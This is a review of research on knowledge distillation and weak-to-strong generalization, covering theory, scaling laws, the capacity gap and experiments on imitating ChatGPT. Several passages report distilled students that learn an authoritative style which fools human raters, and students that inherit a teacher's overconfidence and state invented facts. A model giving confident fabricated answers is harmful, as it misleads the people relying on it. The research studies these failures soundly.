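Suppose the truth is y = 2x, so the correct values at x = 1 and x = 2 are 2 and 4. The teacher predicts 3 and 4, for an average squared error of 0.5. The student can represent only straight lines through the origin, and the line closest to the teacher's predictions is y = 2.2x. Its predictions, 2.2 and 4.4, have a misfit of 0.4 and an error of 0.1. The student's error is lower than the teacher's because no line through the origin can reproduce the teacher's mistake at x = 1 and also match its correct prediction at x = 2.

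In the geometric proof, training finds the function closest to the teacher among all the functions the student can represent. If the set of these functions is convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of its members, and also contains the truth, then the lines from the trained student to the teacher and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. Pythagoras' theorem then gives the inequality.

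Both conditions on the set matter. A student that trains only its final layer has a convex set of options, while one that trains all its layers generally does not. The second is a particular problem for ordinary distillation into a small model, because the student may disagree with its teacher when it cannot represent the truth, and this kind of disagreement brings no gain. Charikar and colleagues give a version for students that can get within a squared distance ε of the truth, but it adds an error term proportional to √ε. At ε = 0.01 that term is a multiple of 0.1, which could cancel a modest gain. Another error term accounts for the limited number of training examples, and reducing it tenfold takes 10,000 times as much data. Poor training also causes disagreement, and the inequality does not guarantee any gain from it.

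*Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) proves that a student can copy all its teacher's mistakes in the training data and still surpass the teacher. The teacher's labels are barely better than coin flips, and the student fits every one of them exactly. Its accuracy on new examples nonetheless approaches 100% if there are enough labels, though it guesses at random if there are too few. The student's features emphasise the direction that determines the right answer, so the faint signal in the labels adds up along that direction. The errors spread over a very large number of other directions, each of which has little effect on a new example. The result is consistent with the misfit inequality, which measures disagreement over all possible inputs and not just the training examples.

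### Neighbouring examples

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) focuses on which examples the teacher gets wrong, a question the theories so far barely cover. In its example, the teacher labels reviews containing "incredible" as positive and those containing "horrible" as negative. It mislabels some reviews and leaves those with neither word unlabelled. A student that only counts words can put all its weight on the same two words, match every label and learn nothing more. A student built on a pretrained representation of sentences improves on the teacher's labels and also correctly labels many of the reviews the teacher left unlabelled.

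The explanation uses neighbourhoods, such as the set of all paraphrases of a sentence. Suppose five reviews make the same point in different words, and the teacher labels four of them correctly. A student that treats paraphrases alike must give all five the same label. The correct label contradicts one training example and the wrong one contradicts four, so training favours the correct label. Lang and colleagues call the general condition expansion. For every sufficiently large set U of bad examples, meaning mislabelled or unlabelled ones,

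share of good examples that are neighbours of U > c × U's share of the bad examples

where c is a positive constant, and larger values give stronger guarantees. The condition need only hold for sets of errors that the student could actually make. The student must also be robust on average, giving most examples the same label as most of their neighbours.

The theory also predicts when the student will fail. If the teacher gets four of the five paraphrases wrong, the same student will get all five wrong. The student therefore corrects the teacher's scattered errors but keeps the consistent ones, as an ideal student does when sampled at low temperature. Lang and colleagues show how to check for expansion in a finite dataset and found evidence for it in their own data, but they describe these experiments as limited in scope.

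### Knowledge the student already has

In a second model, Moniri and Hassani let the student penalise some directions more than others. A student whose penalties suit the task can beat even a perfectly tuned teacher. They suggest that a better architecture or better pretraining could provide such penalties.

In a third model, the target combines an easy part, specific to the task, with a hard part that many tasks share. The teacher learns only the easy part from its data. A pretrained student already knows the hard part and learns the easy one from the teacher's labels. If each part accounts for half of the target, the teacher's error is about 0.5 and the student's can be close to zero, far below the e² limit of 0.25. This is possible because that limit assumes the student learns about the target only through the teacher. The proof covers only one training step on the networks' first layers,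 so it does not establish whether the student would retain the hard part over a long training run.

*From Linear to Nonlinear* proves that weak-to-strong gains are also possible when the student learns its features during training. The teacher is a linear image-processing network, and the student is a nonlinear one with two layers.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Strong Model?*, cover strong and weak teachers in one theory. They rank the directions in which the data vary by the amount of variation in each. A model learns the directions with the most variation first, and noise may prevent it from learning those with the least. A weak or equal teacher passes on random errors from its own training, but a student with suitable features can filter them out and so surpass the teacher. A strong teacher's labels contain less noise than the raw data, so the student can learn directions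 it would otherwise have missed. This is a gain over the same student trained without a teacher, not over the teacher. In the theory, a mismatch between the two models' features is a separate source of error, which filtering noise does not remove.

### When imitation and the task conflict

In Hara and Hino's model, the truth depends on a hidden factor that the teacher cannot represent, and the student has no other source of information about it. They prove that making this factor more important does not change training at all. The student still imitates the teacher just as closely, but its error on the real task rises, so a falling distillation loss cannot reveal the problem. In earlier linear models that Hara and Hino review, students did surpass imperfect teachers, but those teachers had random errors that a student could average out, and averaging cannot recover a missing factor. Fixing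 the problem requires a better teacher or another source of data. If a student fails to imitate its teacher at all, the student may instead be too small.

The opposite conflict arises when the student is ahead. Yuan and Tao (2026), in *Learning Beyond Full Imitation*, consider a student that gives every wrong answer no more probability than its teacher does. They prove that any change which brings the student's full distribution closer to the teacher's must then shrink its lead over at least one wrong answer. In their example, the first answer is correct:

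| | Correct answer | Wrong answer A | Wrong answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Student | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Student after selective learning | 0.946 | 0.023 | 0.032 |

Full imitation would lower the student's confidence in the correct answer from 0.90 towards 0.40. The teacher may still be useful, though, because it assigns B a higher probability than A, while the student does the reverse. The last row uses the teacher's 5:7 ratio between the wrong answers without reducing the correct answer's lead over either. This requires raising confidence in the correct answer to at least 0.946.

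Yuan and Tao built a training method on this idea. It beat standard distillation by 0.47 percentage points on a set of images and by 0.35 on a set of user requests. Removing the step that protects the student's lead barely changed the results, so most of the benefit probably came from learning the ratios separately. The method needs the correct answer for every training example.

### How well the assumptions fit language models

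Linear theories are a reasonable first approximation to light fine-tuning. Wu, Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning a language model behaves roughly like linear regression on the features it learned in pretraining. But Moniri and Hassani point out that Burns and colleagues saw larger gains when they updated the whole network than when they trained only a final layer. The linear theories leave out changes to the features, which evidently contribute to the gains.

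The most plausible assumption is that the student has knowledge from pretraining. It is nearly as plausible that the student tends to treat paraphrases alike, and reasonable to suppose that a large pretrained student can represent the right answer to a simple classification task. The assumption that the teacher's errors are random and independent is harder to defend. Lang and colleagues object that a model labelling data makes the same mistake every time it sees the same input, unlike the random noise that many theories assume. Text sampled from a teacher does contain some random errors, but regularization could remove only those.

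Early stopping is realistic because fine-tuning runs are often short. The best stopping time, penalty and α all depend on the correct labels, so a developer without those labels has to guess these settings, and a poor guess can erase the gain.

Theory differs most from practice in the form of the output. Nearly all these theorems concern a single number or label per input. A reasoning trace may contain thousands of tokens, each dependent on those before it, and one early error can ruin the answer. The theorems do not establish whether a student that filters out its teacher's errors token by token would also reach better final answers.

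## Experiments that vary how strong the teacher is

In theory, a weak teacher can help a student, and one that is too strong can hurt it. Researchers test how often either happens with real networks by keeping the student fixed and changing the teacher.

Two early studies of image recognition produced students that beat their teachers. In *Born Again Neural Networks*, Furlanello and colleagues (2018) trained image classifiers to imitate already trained classifiers of the same architecture. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, one network misclassified about 17.2% of the test images, while its third-generation student misclassified about 15.5%. Teacher and student learned from the same pictures, and the only additional information the student received was the teacher's soft labels.

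In *Self-Training with Noisy Student Improves ImageNet Classification*, Xie and colleagues (2020) trained a teacher on about 1.3 million labelled photographs and used it to label another 300 million. The student learned from both sets, with its pictures distorted and random parts of its network switched off during training. After several rounds, with larger students in the later ones, accuracy rose from the first teacher's 85.0% to 88.4%. The larger network reached only 85.5% without the extra photographs, so its size accounted for little of the gain.

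### A formula for the student's loss

Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple, studied the question systematically for language models. Their models had between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters and trained on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. Some teachers were larger than their students and some smaller. The students learned from soft labels alone, on text that their teachers had not seen. From 697 results, the researchers fitted a formula that predicts a student's cross-entropy on real text to within about 1%:

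student loss = teacher loss + (1 / teacher loss^c) × [1 + (teacher loss / (d × solo loss))^(1/f)]^(−h) × (A / N^a + B / D^b)^g

N is the number of parameters in the student, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The solo loss is the loss the same student would reach on the same number of tokens without a teacher. The remaining letters are positive constants.

The first term, the teacher's loss, is the loss the student would reach if it copied the teacher perfectly. The rest of the formula is how far the student falls short of that. The last bracket shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more text. The factor before it, in square brackets, is close to zero when the teacher is weaker than the student would be alone, and so easy to copy, and it approaches one when the teacher is much stronger. The remaining factor, 1 / teacher loss^c, makes each further improvement in the teacher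 harder to copy.

Consider a student with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of training. The published constants give it a solo loss of 2.37 and the following losses with a teacher:

| Teacher's loss | Student's loss |
|---|---|
| 2.6 | 2.60 |
| 2.4 | 2.42 |
| 2.2 | 2.32 |
| 2.0 | 2.28 |
| 1.7 | 2.25 |
| 1.4 | 2.35 |

With the two weakest teachers, the student almost exactly matches its teacher but would have done better training without one. With the next two, the student reaches a lower loss than it would without a teacher, but falls further behind the teacher. The last two rows are extrapolations to teachers stronger than any in the study, and in the last row the student's loss rises even though its teacher is better.

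The teacher's size and training appear in the formula only through its loss. A small teacher trained for a long time should therefore produce the same student as a large one trained briefly, if their losses are equal.

### Why a better teacher can produce a worse student

The researchers also observed this reversal, the capacity gap, among the teachers they actually trained. They prove that it can occur even with unlimited data, in a model where each network has a limited total strength to divide among patterns. Suppose the target has strength 4 on a simple pattern and 3 on a complex one, strengths combine like the sides of a right triangle, and every network's total strength is limited to 4. A teacher that can represent only the simple pattern gives it the full strength of 4 and has an error of 3. A better teacher, which can represent both, has to scale them down to 3.2 and 2.4, and has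 an error of 1. A student that can represent only the simple pattern cannot learn the complex one from the better teacher. It learns a strength of 3.2 from that teacher instead of 4 from the first, so its own error rises from 3 to 3.1.

Experiments with small networks on an artificial puzzle showed the same pattern. A student's accuracy eventually fell as its teacher became wider, and a large teacher of fixed size also became less useful when it had trained on more data. The gap therefore depends on how much the teacher has learned, which can increase with either its size or its training data.

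### When students beat their teachers, and when distillation pays

The formula adds only positive terms to the teacher's loss, so it never predicts that a student will surpass its teacher. In the experiments, some students that were larger than their teachers did surpass them temporarily. As such a student trained on more of its teacher's predictions, its loss fell below the teacher's and then rose until the two matched. As in the theories of early stopping, a larger student with enough examples ends up copying its teacher's errors too. Busbridge and colleagues point out that this explains only why the student loses its lead, not how it gets ahead.

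A lower loss may still not justify the cost. Running a model on one token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. The total bill is therefore roughly

6 × student size × student tokens + 2 × teacher size × student tokens + 6 × teacher size × teacher tokens

For a student with 1 billion parameters and a teacher with 7 billion, each token takes 6 billion operations to train the student and 14 billion to produce the teacher's predictions. A developer who has to compute those predictions should prefer a small teacher trained for a long time to a large one with the same loss.

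If a good teacher already exists, distillation gives a better student than ordinary training up to a certain budget, which is higher for larger students. Beyond that budget, ordinary training does as well as distillation from the ideal teacher and better than distillation from any other teacher. If the developer must first train a teacher and will use it for only one student, ordinary training is better unless the budget is enormous, in which case the two methods do about equally well.

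These conclusions are about predicting text. Most of the models scored close to chance on harder tests of knowledge and mathematics, and Busbridge and colleagues caution that they did not test distillation on generated text.

### A rule for the teacher's size

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models*, propose the simpler rule that the best teacher has about 2.5 times as many parameters as its student. They derived it from two families of models with at most 2.8 billion parameters, where the best pairings lay almost exactly on a straight line. They then distilled students with 3 billion parameters from three sizes of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. Each table cell gives the teacher's score followed by the student's, in percent.

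| Teacher's parameters | Exam questions (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Programming (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 46.0 → 28.5 | 14.1 → 8.1 | 12.8 → 11.0 |
| 13 billion | 55.3 → 26.8 | 24.1 → 5.3 | 14.0 → 10.4 |
| 70 billion | 68.6 → 26.9 | 53.4 → 3.6 | 28.7 → 7.3 |

The smallest teacher, which was the closest to the rule, produced the best student on all three tests. No student came close to surpassing its teacher, and the students learned very little on the exam questions, where guessing scores 25%.

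The experiment does not hold the student fixed, because the researchers made each student by deleting the less important parts of its own teacher and then distilling into what was left. Cutting the 70-billion-parameter teacher to 3 billion removes about 96% of the network, compared with 57% for the 7-billion-parameter teacher, and this greater damage could account for much of the decline.

Another of their results counts against any rule based on size alone. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, trained on 15 trillion tokens compared with Llama 2's 2 trillion, produced a student that scored 31.7%, 10.4% and 18.5% on the same tests. This teacher was stronger than the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on all three tests and still produced a much better student than that model did. Some of the improvement may come from the weights the student inherited. Busbridge and colleagues treat the 2.5 rule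 as the special case of their own law in which every teacher has had the compute-optimal amount of training for its size.

### Twenty-four teachers for one student

Lu and Liu varied the teacher's size and the amount of text it trained on separately. They trained 24 teachers, one for each combination of four sizes (0.7, 1.7, 3.8 and 8 billion parameters) and six amounts of text (from 10 to 300 billion tokens). Each taught an identical student, which had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 50 billion tokens. The student learned from real text as well as from the teacher. For each teacher, they tried six values of α, the weight on the teacher's predictions, and reported the best. They measured perplexity on text like the training data, perplexity on 11 other collections of text, and accuracy on 15 multiple-choice benchmarks. All gains are relative to the same student trained without a teacher.

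Most teachers helped, including some that were smaller than the student and had trained on less text. A teacher with 0.7 billion parameters, trained on 30 billion tokens, raised the student's benchmark accuracy by 1.3%, although it made both kinds of perplexity slightly worse. Only the two smallest teacher sizes, when trained on 10 billion tokens, made the student worse on all three measures.

One teacher had the same size and amount of training as the student and differed only in its random seed. It improved the student's perplexity on familiar text by 1.0%, perplexity on other text by 3.5% and accuracy by 1.5%. The student reached about 40.7% accuracy, compared with 39.9% for the teacher and 40.1% for the student trained alone. This resembles the result for born-again networks, but the student had two advantages. The seed also determined which passages each model read, so the teacher could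 pass on information from text the student had never seen. The student also trained on real text, which could correct the teacher's errors. When Lu and Liu removed the real text from the loss, the same teacher made the student worse on all three measures, by 5.9%, 5.6% and 0.9% respectively.

Busbridge and colleagues had found that the exact value of α hardly matters above 0.5 unless the teacher is weak. Lu and Liu's results agree for weak teachers, and with strong teachers they also found that dropping the real text usually made the student only slightly worse.

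The reversal appears among the teachers trained on 300 billion tokens. The table gives the teachers' benchmark accuracy and the student's gain in accuracy under three ways of setting α.

| Teacher's parameters | Teacher's accuracy | Gain, best α for accuracy | Gain, one α for all measures | Gain, no real text in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion | 40.1% | +1.5% | +1.5% | −0.3% |
| 1.7 billion | 43.2% | +4.3% | +3.2% | +3.6% |
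| 3.8 billion | 45.4% | +3.5% | +2.8% | +2.1% |
| 8 billion | 46.6% | +2.8% | +2.8% | +1.2% |

From the second row down, the gains shrink as the teachers get better. Training the 8-billion-parameter teacher for longer also reduced the gain, from 4.3% after 30 billion tokens to 2.8% after 300 billion. The gains are relative to a baseline of 40.1%, so these two are about 1.7 and 1.1 percentage points. Even the best student, at roughly 41.8%, scored lower than its teacher.

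A difference of 0.6 points could be partly due to chance, since two ordinary models with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 50 billion tokens with different seeds, scored 42.9% and 42.2%. Picking the best of six values of α for each measure also favours lucky runs, and the reversal shrinks considerably when the same value is used for all measures. The reversal still appears when the student learns from soft labels alone, and a weaker version appears in perplexity on unfamiliar text. There is therefore good evidence that gains level off, but weaker evidence that they fall.

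Training on twice as much text helped a model of the student's size about as much as distillation from the best teacher did. Trained without distillation on 100 billion tokens, the model reached a perplexity of 11.2 and an accuracy of 41.9%. The best distilled students, trained on 50 billion tokens, reached about 11.6 and 41.8%. Training the 8-billion-parameter teacher on 300 billion tokens takes roughly 28 times as much computation as training the student, which supports the advice not to train a teacher for a single student.

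The benefit also seems to shrink with longer training. When teacher and student both trained on 300 billion tokens, the teacher that differed only in its seed improved the student's perplexity on familiar text by 0.2%. Lu and Liu tested only one value of α at that scale, so a different value might have produced a larger improvement.

On familiar text, the results support the claim that only the teacher's loss matters. With a high α, teachers of all four sizes fell on nearly the same curve. On unfamiliar text they did not, and smaller teachers trained for longer often helped more than larger ones with a lower loss. A developer who cares about other tasks may therefore choose the wrong teacher by relying on a formula fitted to loss on the training distribution.

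To see where the gains came from, Lu and Liu compared the teacher with a student trained alone, counting a model as right on a token if the correct one was among its ten most probable. On the 2–5% of tokens that only the teacher got right, distillation improved perplexity by 30–40%. On the 2–4% that only the student trained alone got right, distillation made it 55–65% worse. They conclude that a distilled student absorbs both the teacher's knowledge and its errors, which would explain why some weight on real text helps. But part of both effects comes from how the tokens were sorted, because any second training run would tend to do better on tokens the first run missed and worse on those it got right.

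The gains were also concentrated on tokens the solo student was uncertain about. Lu and Liu take this as evidence that distillation is not merely regularization. It is evidence against explaining the gains by label smoothing, a simple form of regularization that spreads a little probability over all tokens and mainly affects confident predictions. It is weaker evidence against explaining them by the more selective kinds of regularization in the mathematical results.

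### Weak teachers for strong students

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced weak-to-strong training at OpenAI as a model of a future in which people supervise systems more capable than themselves. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels for a task, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a large model on those labels. They then compared the large model with a copy fine-tuned on correct labels, the ceiling:

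share of gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap. A fraction above zero means that the student surpassed its teacher, but if the fraction is below one, the student would have scored higher had it been trained on correct labels.

The results depended heavily on the task:

- On standard language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the gap. An extra term in the loss, which rewarded the student for confident predictions even when they contradicted the teacher, raised this to nearly 80%.
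- On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing from the smallest teachers, but sometimes over 40% when teacher and student were closer in size.
- In reward modelling, where the task is to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%.

According to *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (2024), the GPT-4 students typically performed at a level between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on language tasks. Training on poor labels therefore left much of GPT-4's ability unused. Burns and colleagues found no method that worked in every setting and described their methods as proofs of concept.

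They explained the gains as elicitation: the student already knows how to do the task from pretraining, and the teacher's labels mainly indicate which task to do. Goel and colleagues tested whether the student also learns new things from the teacher. Following an open-model reproduction by Scherlis and colleagues, they paired four teachers of 1–3 billion parameters with three students of 7–9 billion, and trained each pair on 15 of the original language tasks with the confidence term. Average accuracy was:

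| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Teacher | 79.2% |
| Student after training on the teacher's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 86.3% |

The students recovered about 46% of the gap, so the effect does not depend on OpenAI's models. But the "weak" teachers were weak only in size. They had been fine-tuned on correct labels, so they started 4.1 points ahead of the students on the tasks, and more than half of the students' average gain of 7.4 points came from catching up to the teachers.

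Students gained more on tasks where their errors differed more from the teacher's before training. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, although it weakened to −0.35 after the researchers corrected for the accuracy gap between student and teacher. Charikar and colleagues also link the gain to disagreement, but their measure requires the trained student. Similarity can be measured before training, so it could help a developer choose a teacher.

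Goel and colleagues then compared answers to individual questions. On questions that the teacher got wrong and the student trained on correct labels got right, the student trained on the teacher's labels scored 71.9%. Only knowledge the student already had can explain that, which supports elicitation. On questions that the teacher got right and the student trained on correct labels got wrong, the student trained on the teacher's labels scored 42.2%, which they attribute to knowledge passed on by the teacher. This second figure probably overstates the transfer, because two training runs of the same model often disagree on borderline questions, so the student trained on the teacher's labels will get some of these questions right by chance.

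If teachers do pass on knowledge, a student could score higher than one trained only on correct labels. A student that combined everything the teacher knew with everything it could learn from correct labels would score 89.2%, and the students recovered only a third of the gap to that score. To reach it, a student would have to know which source to trust on each question. The potential gain also depends on the teacher and student making different mistakes, which is less common among more capable models.

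## Experiments on copying a chatbot's answers

In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University released Alpaca, a version of Meta's LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model. Later that month, another team released Vicuna, trained on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online, and reported that it reached about 90% of ChatGPT's quality as judged by GPT-4.

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested whether students of this kind had really come so close to their teacher. An expanded version, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (2024), added tests of mathematics and summarization. It also softened the conclusion from calling imitation a false promise to finding that it falls short in many ways.

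### What imitation improved

The student models were GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 billion and 13 billion). The researchers trained each for one pass over a set of ChatGPT answers, with sets ranging from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens. For broad imitation, they collected about 50,000 conversations from the website ShareGPT, 27,000 answers from a research dataset and 10,000 exchanges with chatbots on Discord.

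About 70 crowd workers then compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model wrote each answer. They rated roughly 70% of the best student's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. GPT-4's ratings of the answers followed the same trends but favored ChatGPT slightly more. The prompts excluded programming and languages other than English because crowd workers could not judge those reliably.

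On benchmarks of exam questions, factual questions, programming and school mathematics, however, students trained on the broad data did no better than the base models they started from, and sometimes did worse. Imitating ChatGPT on a single task worked much better. For factual questions, the researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers like those in the test. For summaries, they used its summaries of 200,000 passages. The table gives the percentage of factual questions answered correctly and a score for how much a summary's words overlap with those of a reference summary.

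| Training data | Facts, 7 billion | Facts, 13 billion | Summaries, 7 billion | Summaries, 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 | 22.1 | 27.3 |
| Broad imitation | 10 | 15 | 28.7 | 30.7 |
| Imitation of one task | 22 | 27 | 29.2 | 33.6 |
| ChatGPT itself | 31 | 31 | 39.9 | 39.9 |

On factual questions, targeted data closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between the larger base model and ChatGPT, while broad data widened the gap. On summaries, broad data helped the smaller student nearly as much as targeted data did, probably because the article supplies the facts and the student mostly has to learn what a summary should look like.

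Gudibande and colleagues conclude that a better base model helps far more than more imitation data. With broad data, moving from 7 billion to 13 billion parameters raised the factual score from 10 to 15, and larger models also received better ratings. Adding broad data left the ratings flat and lowered the factual score. But the conclusion depends on the kind of data. A 7-billion-parameter student trained on 6,000 relevant examples scored 22, while the 13-billion-parameter base model scored 20. The widest comparison of base models, from GPT-2 to LLaMA, also changed the pretraining data, so it does not isolate the effect of size.

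### Why human raters missed the errors

The students had learned to write like ChatGPT. The last column below compares a second ChatGPT answer with the first, as a rough upper limit on similarity.

| | LLaMA | After 20 million tokens | After 150 million tokens | ChatGPT again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Adds a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
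| Sounds authoritative, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

In one example, a user asked how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE, an older reinforcement-learning algorithm. The teacher and student both gave an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary. The student's list included the claim that REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, but REINFORCE uses no critic. A crowd worker would need to know the field or look up the claim to notice the error.

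Other experiments support this explanation. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), crowd workers missed more factual errors when an answer sounded assertive. *Style Over Substance* (2023) had GPT-4 write answers with deliberate flaws and found that judges preferred answers with factual errors to ones that were short or ungrammatical.

Automated judges can make the same mistake. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 1,000 general chat examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. The chat copy solved 14.7% of a set of school mathematics problems, while the mathematics copy solved 46.5%. But a judge based on GPT-4o preferred the chat copy's answers 84.4% of the time.

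Style takes fewer examples to learn because every answer in the training data shows how to open, when to use a list and how confident to sound, and the base model has already seen all these forms in pretraining. A particular fact may appear once or never, and learning who wrote one song does not help the model with another. Raghavendra and colleagues measured part of this difference and found that formatting errors levelled off after about 100 training examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the number grew into the thousands. Reasoning is therefore slower to learn than style, but unlike an isolated fact, it carries over to new questions.

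### Whether imitation teaches fabrication

Gudibande and colleagues also endorse an argument, made earlier by John Schulman, Leo Gao and Yoav Goldberg, that imitating a better model can make a student less truthful. Suppose the teacher can name the town where an obscure painter was born and the student cannot. Training rewards the student for naming the town. The student cannot absorb every fact in thousands of such examples, but it can learn to answer this type of question specifically and confidently, even when it lacks the relevant fact. If they are right, a more knowledgeable teacher makes the problem worse, because more of its answers depend on facts the student lacks.

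Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the idea in a controlled experiment. They classed a fact as unknown to Google's PaLM 2-S if the model never produced it in repeated samples from ten different prompts. They then fine-tuned the model on question sets with different shares of unknown facts, all with correct answers. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. The unknown facts did little harm if training stopped at the best point, after five to ten passes through the data, but they did a great deal of harm after 50 passes. A model trained only on unknown facts scored 55.8% on new questions that the original model had answered reliably, compared with 97.5% for a model trained on facts the original knew imperfectly.

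This supports the prediction but probably does not explain the 2023 results. Gudibande and colleagues trained their students on the data only once, which is too few times to learn many new facts. They attribute the lower scores to a mismatch between conversational training and the format of the benchmarks.

Teaching the model to decline gave a better trade-off. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced the unknown answers with "I don't know", the model answered about 22% of all test questions wrongly, down from 57%. It also answered fewer correctly, about 36% compared with 43%, so it had become too cautious on some questions it could have answered.

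Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the damage in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, with a drop of about 15 points on known facts, but they trace it to a different cause. They taught models the locations of invented places, some with realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others with random codes. With a million invented places, the realistic names lowered accuracy on real ones by 39 points and the codes by at most 4. Both should have done equal harm if the models were simply learning to guess. New facts apparently overwrite old ones that the network stores in a similar way.

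Ordinary fine-tuning on real imitation data (15,000 Alpaca examples) modestly reduced accuracy on known facts, from 82.0% to 79.5%. When training included a self-distillation term that kept the model close to its own earlier predictions, accuracy rose to 85.2%.

These experiments do not rule out learned guessing, because they test only questions to which the model originally knew the answer, and a habit of guessing would show up mainly on questions to which it didn't. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tested for guessing more directly in *Stick to What You Know*. They took answers written by people, sorted the claims in them by whether a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model could already recall them, and made three training sets. Each set had the same prompts, with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. The fine-tuned models then wrote biographies of 500 people. The last column is calculated from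 the published counts and percentages.

| Known claims in training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | about 2,500 |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | about 6,500 |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | about 5,700 |

All three models were trained on the same number of refusals, but only the one trained on known claims refused often. This fits the guessing argument, which predicts that a model can learn when to refuse only if the refusals in its training data coincide with gaps in its knowledge. Refusing more often also meant that the model made fewer correct claims. The experiment is good but not conclusive evidence for the argument, because it covers only one base model and the answers in the first set contained more claims on average.

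A student may also copy its teacher's false confidence directly. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) reports that when reinforcement learning makes a teacher overconfident, its students become overconfident too and give invented facts, mostly on questions that test knowledge.

### Replies to the 2023 study

In the first major reply, which came within weeks, Mukherjee and colleagues at Microsoft argued that earlier students had copied answers without the reasoning behind them. To train Orca, a 13-billion-parameter student built on LLaMA, they asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 to explain their answers and collected several million responses. They reported that Orca more than doubled Vicuna's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and matched ChatGPT's score but trailed GPT-4's. *SocraticPO* (2026) groups Orca with Alpaca as fine-tuning on teacher-written examples, and the two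 were trained in much the same way.

Orca is a counterexample to the claim that imitation improves only style. It does not show that the explanations caused the improvement, because its training set was also far larger and drew its questions from academic tasks, which resemble benchmarks more than chat logs do. Gudibande and colleagues had acknowledged that much larger and more varied data might work. Later developers extended the approach by training on long reasoning traces.

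Another objection is that the 2023 students were small and weak, and their data shallow. The researchers concede part of this, saying that they used only simple ways of collecting data and did not try reinforcement learning. The objection is reasonable, since the base model mattered so much in their own results.

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with stronger models and more data in *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training*. The teacher was the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and the student was the 8-billion-parameter version, trained on up to 939,000 examples. After training on five teacher answers to every prompt in the full set, the student averaged 50.5% over five benchmarks, compared with 66.4% for the teacher and 51.6% for the same student trained on the original answers. The student trained on teacher answers scored 9 points below the teacher on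 a test of following detailed instructions and 23 points below it on a demanding exam benchmark, which fits the 2023 pattern. But it scored 19 points below the teacher on another instruction-following test, so a large base model and plenty of data do not guarantee that a student will match its teacher even at following instructions.

Distillation raised the student's average by up to 5 points with only 10,000 examples, but the advantage shrank as the data grew. A stronger teacher, whose training the student's data did not duplicate, restored a gain of about 4 points over the original teacher.

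Targeted imitation still works much better. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), training a student on a teacher's answers to questions based on altered public documents raised its CL-bench score from 13.7% to 22.8%, close to the teacher's 23.9%. The strongest teacher scored 27.0% but produced the weakest student, at 19.7%, which is another instance of the capacity gap. As with the summaries in 2023, the target skill was using supplied text, so the student needed few new facts.

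The contrast between skills and facts also appears with soft labels and much more training. In *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, He, Yen and colleagues (2026) took a 1-billion-parameter student that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained it on 60 billion more. Compared with ordinary training on the same text, distillation improved the student's reasoning but slowed its learning of facts. By that stage, the facts it lacked were mostly ones the teacher was uncertain about too. Where the teacher was most uncertain, distillation pushed the student toward the correct answer only about half as strongly as ordinary training did. Moderate distillation improved both reasoning and recall when it started from an untrained student, so facts can be distilled.

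### How closely students come to resemble their teachers

Hasan (2026), in *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation*, trained Qwen and Llama students on their teachers' answers and measured how closely the students' answers matched. Similarity in meaning rose by 0.074 to 0.862 for the Qwen student and by 0.060 to 0.874 for the Llama student, on a scale where identical answers score 1. A judge from another model family could pick out the Qwen teacher's answer about 66% of the time before distillation and 58% after, where guessing gives 50%. The remaining differences were clearest in style and formatting, on reworded or distorted prompts, and on technical questions.

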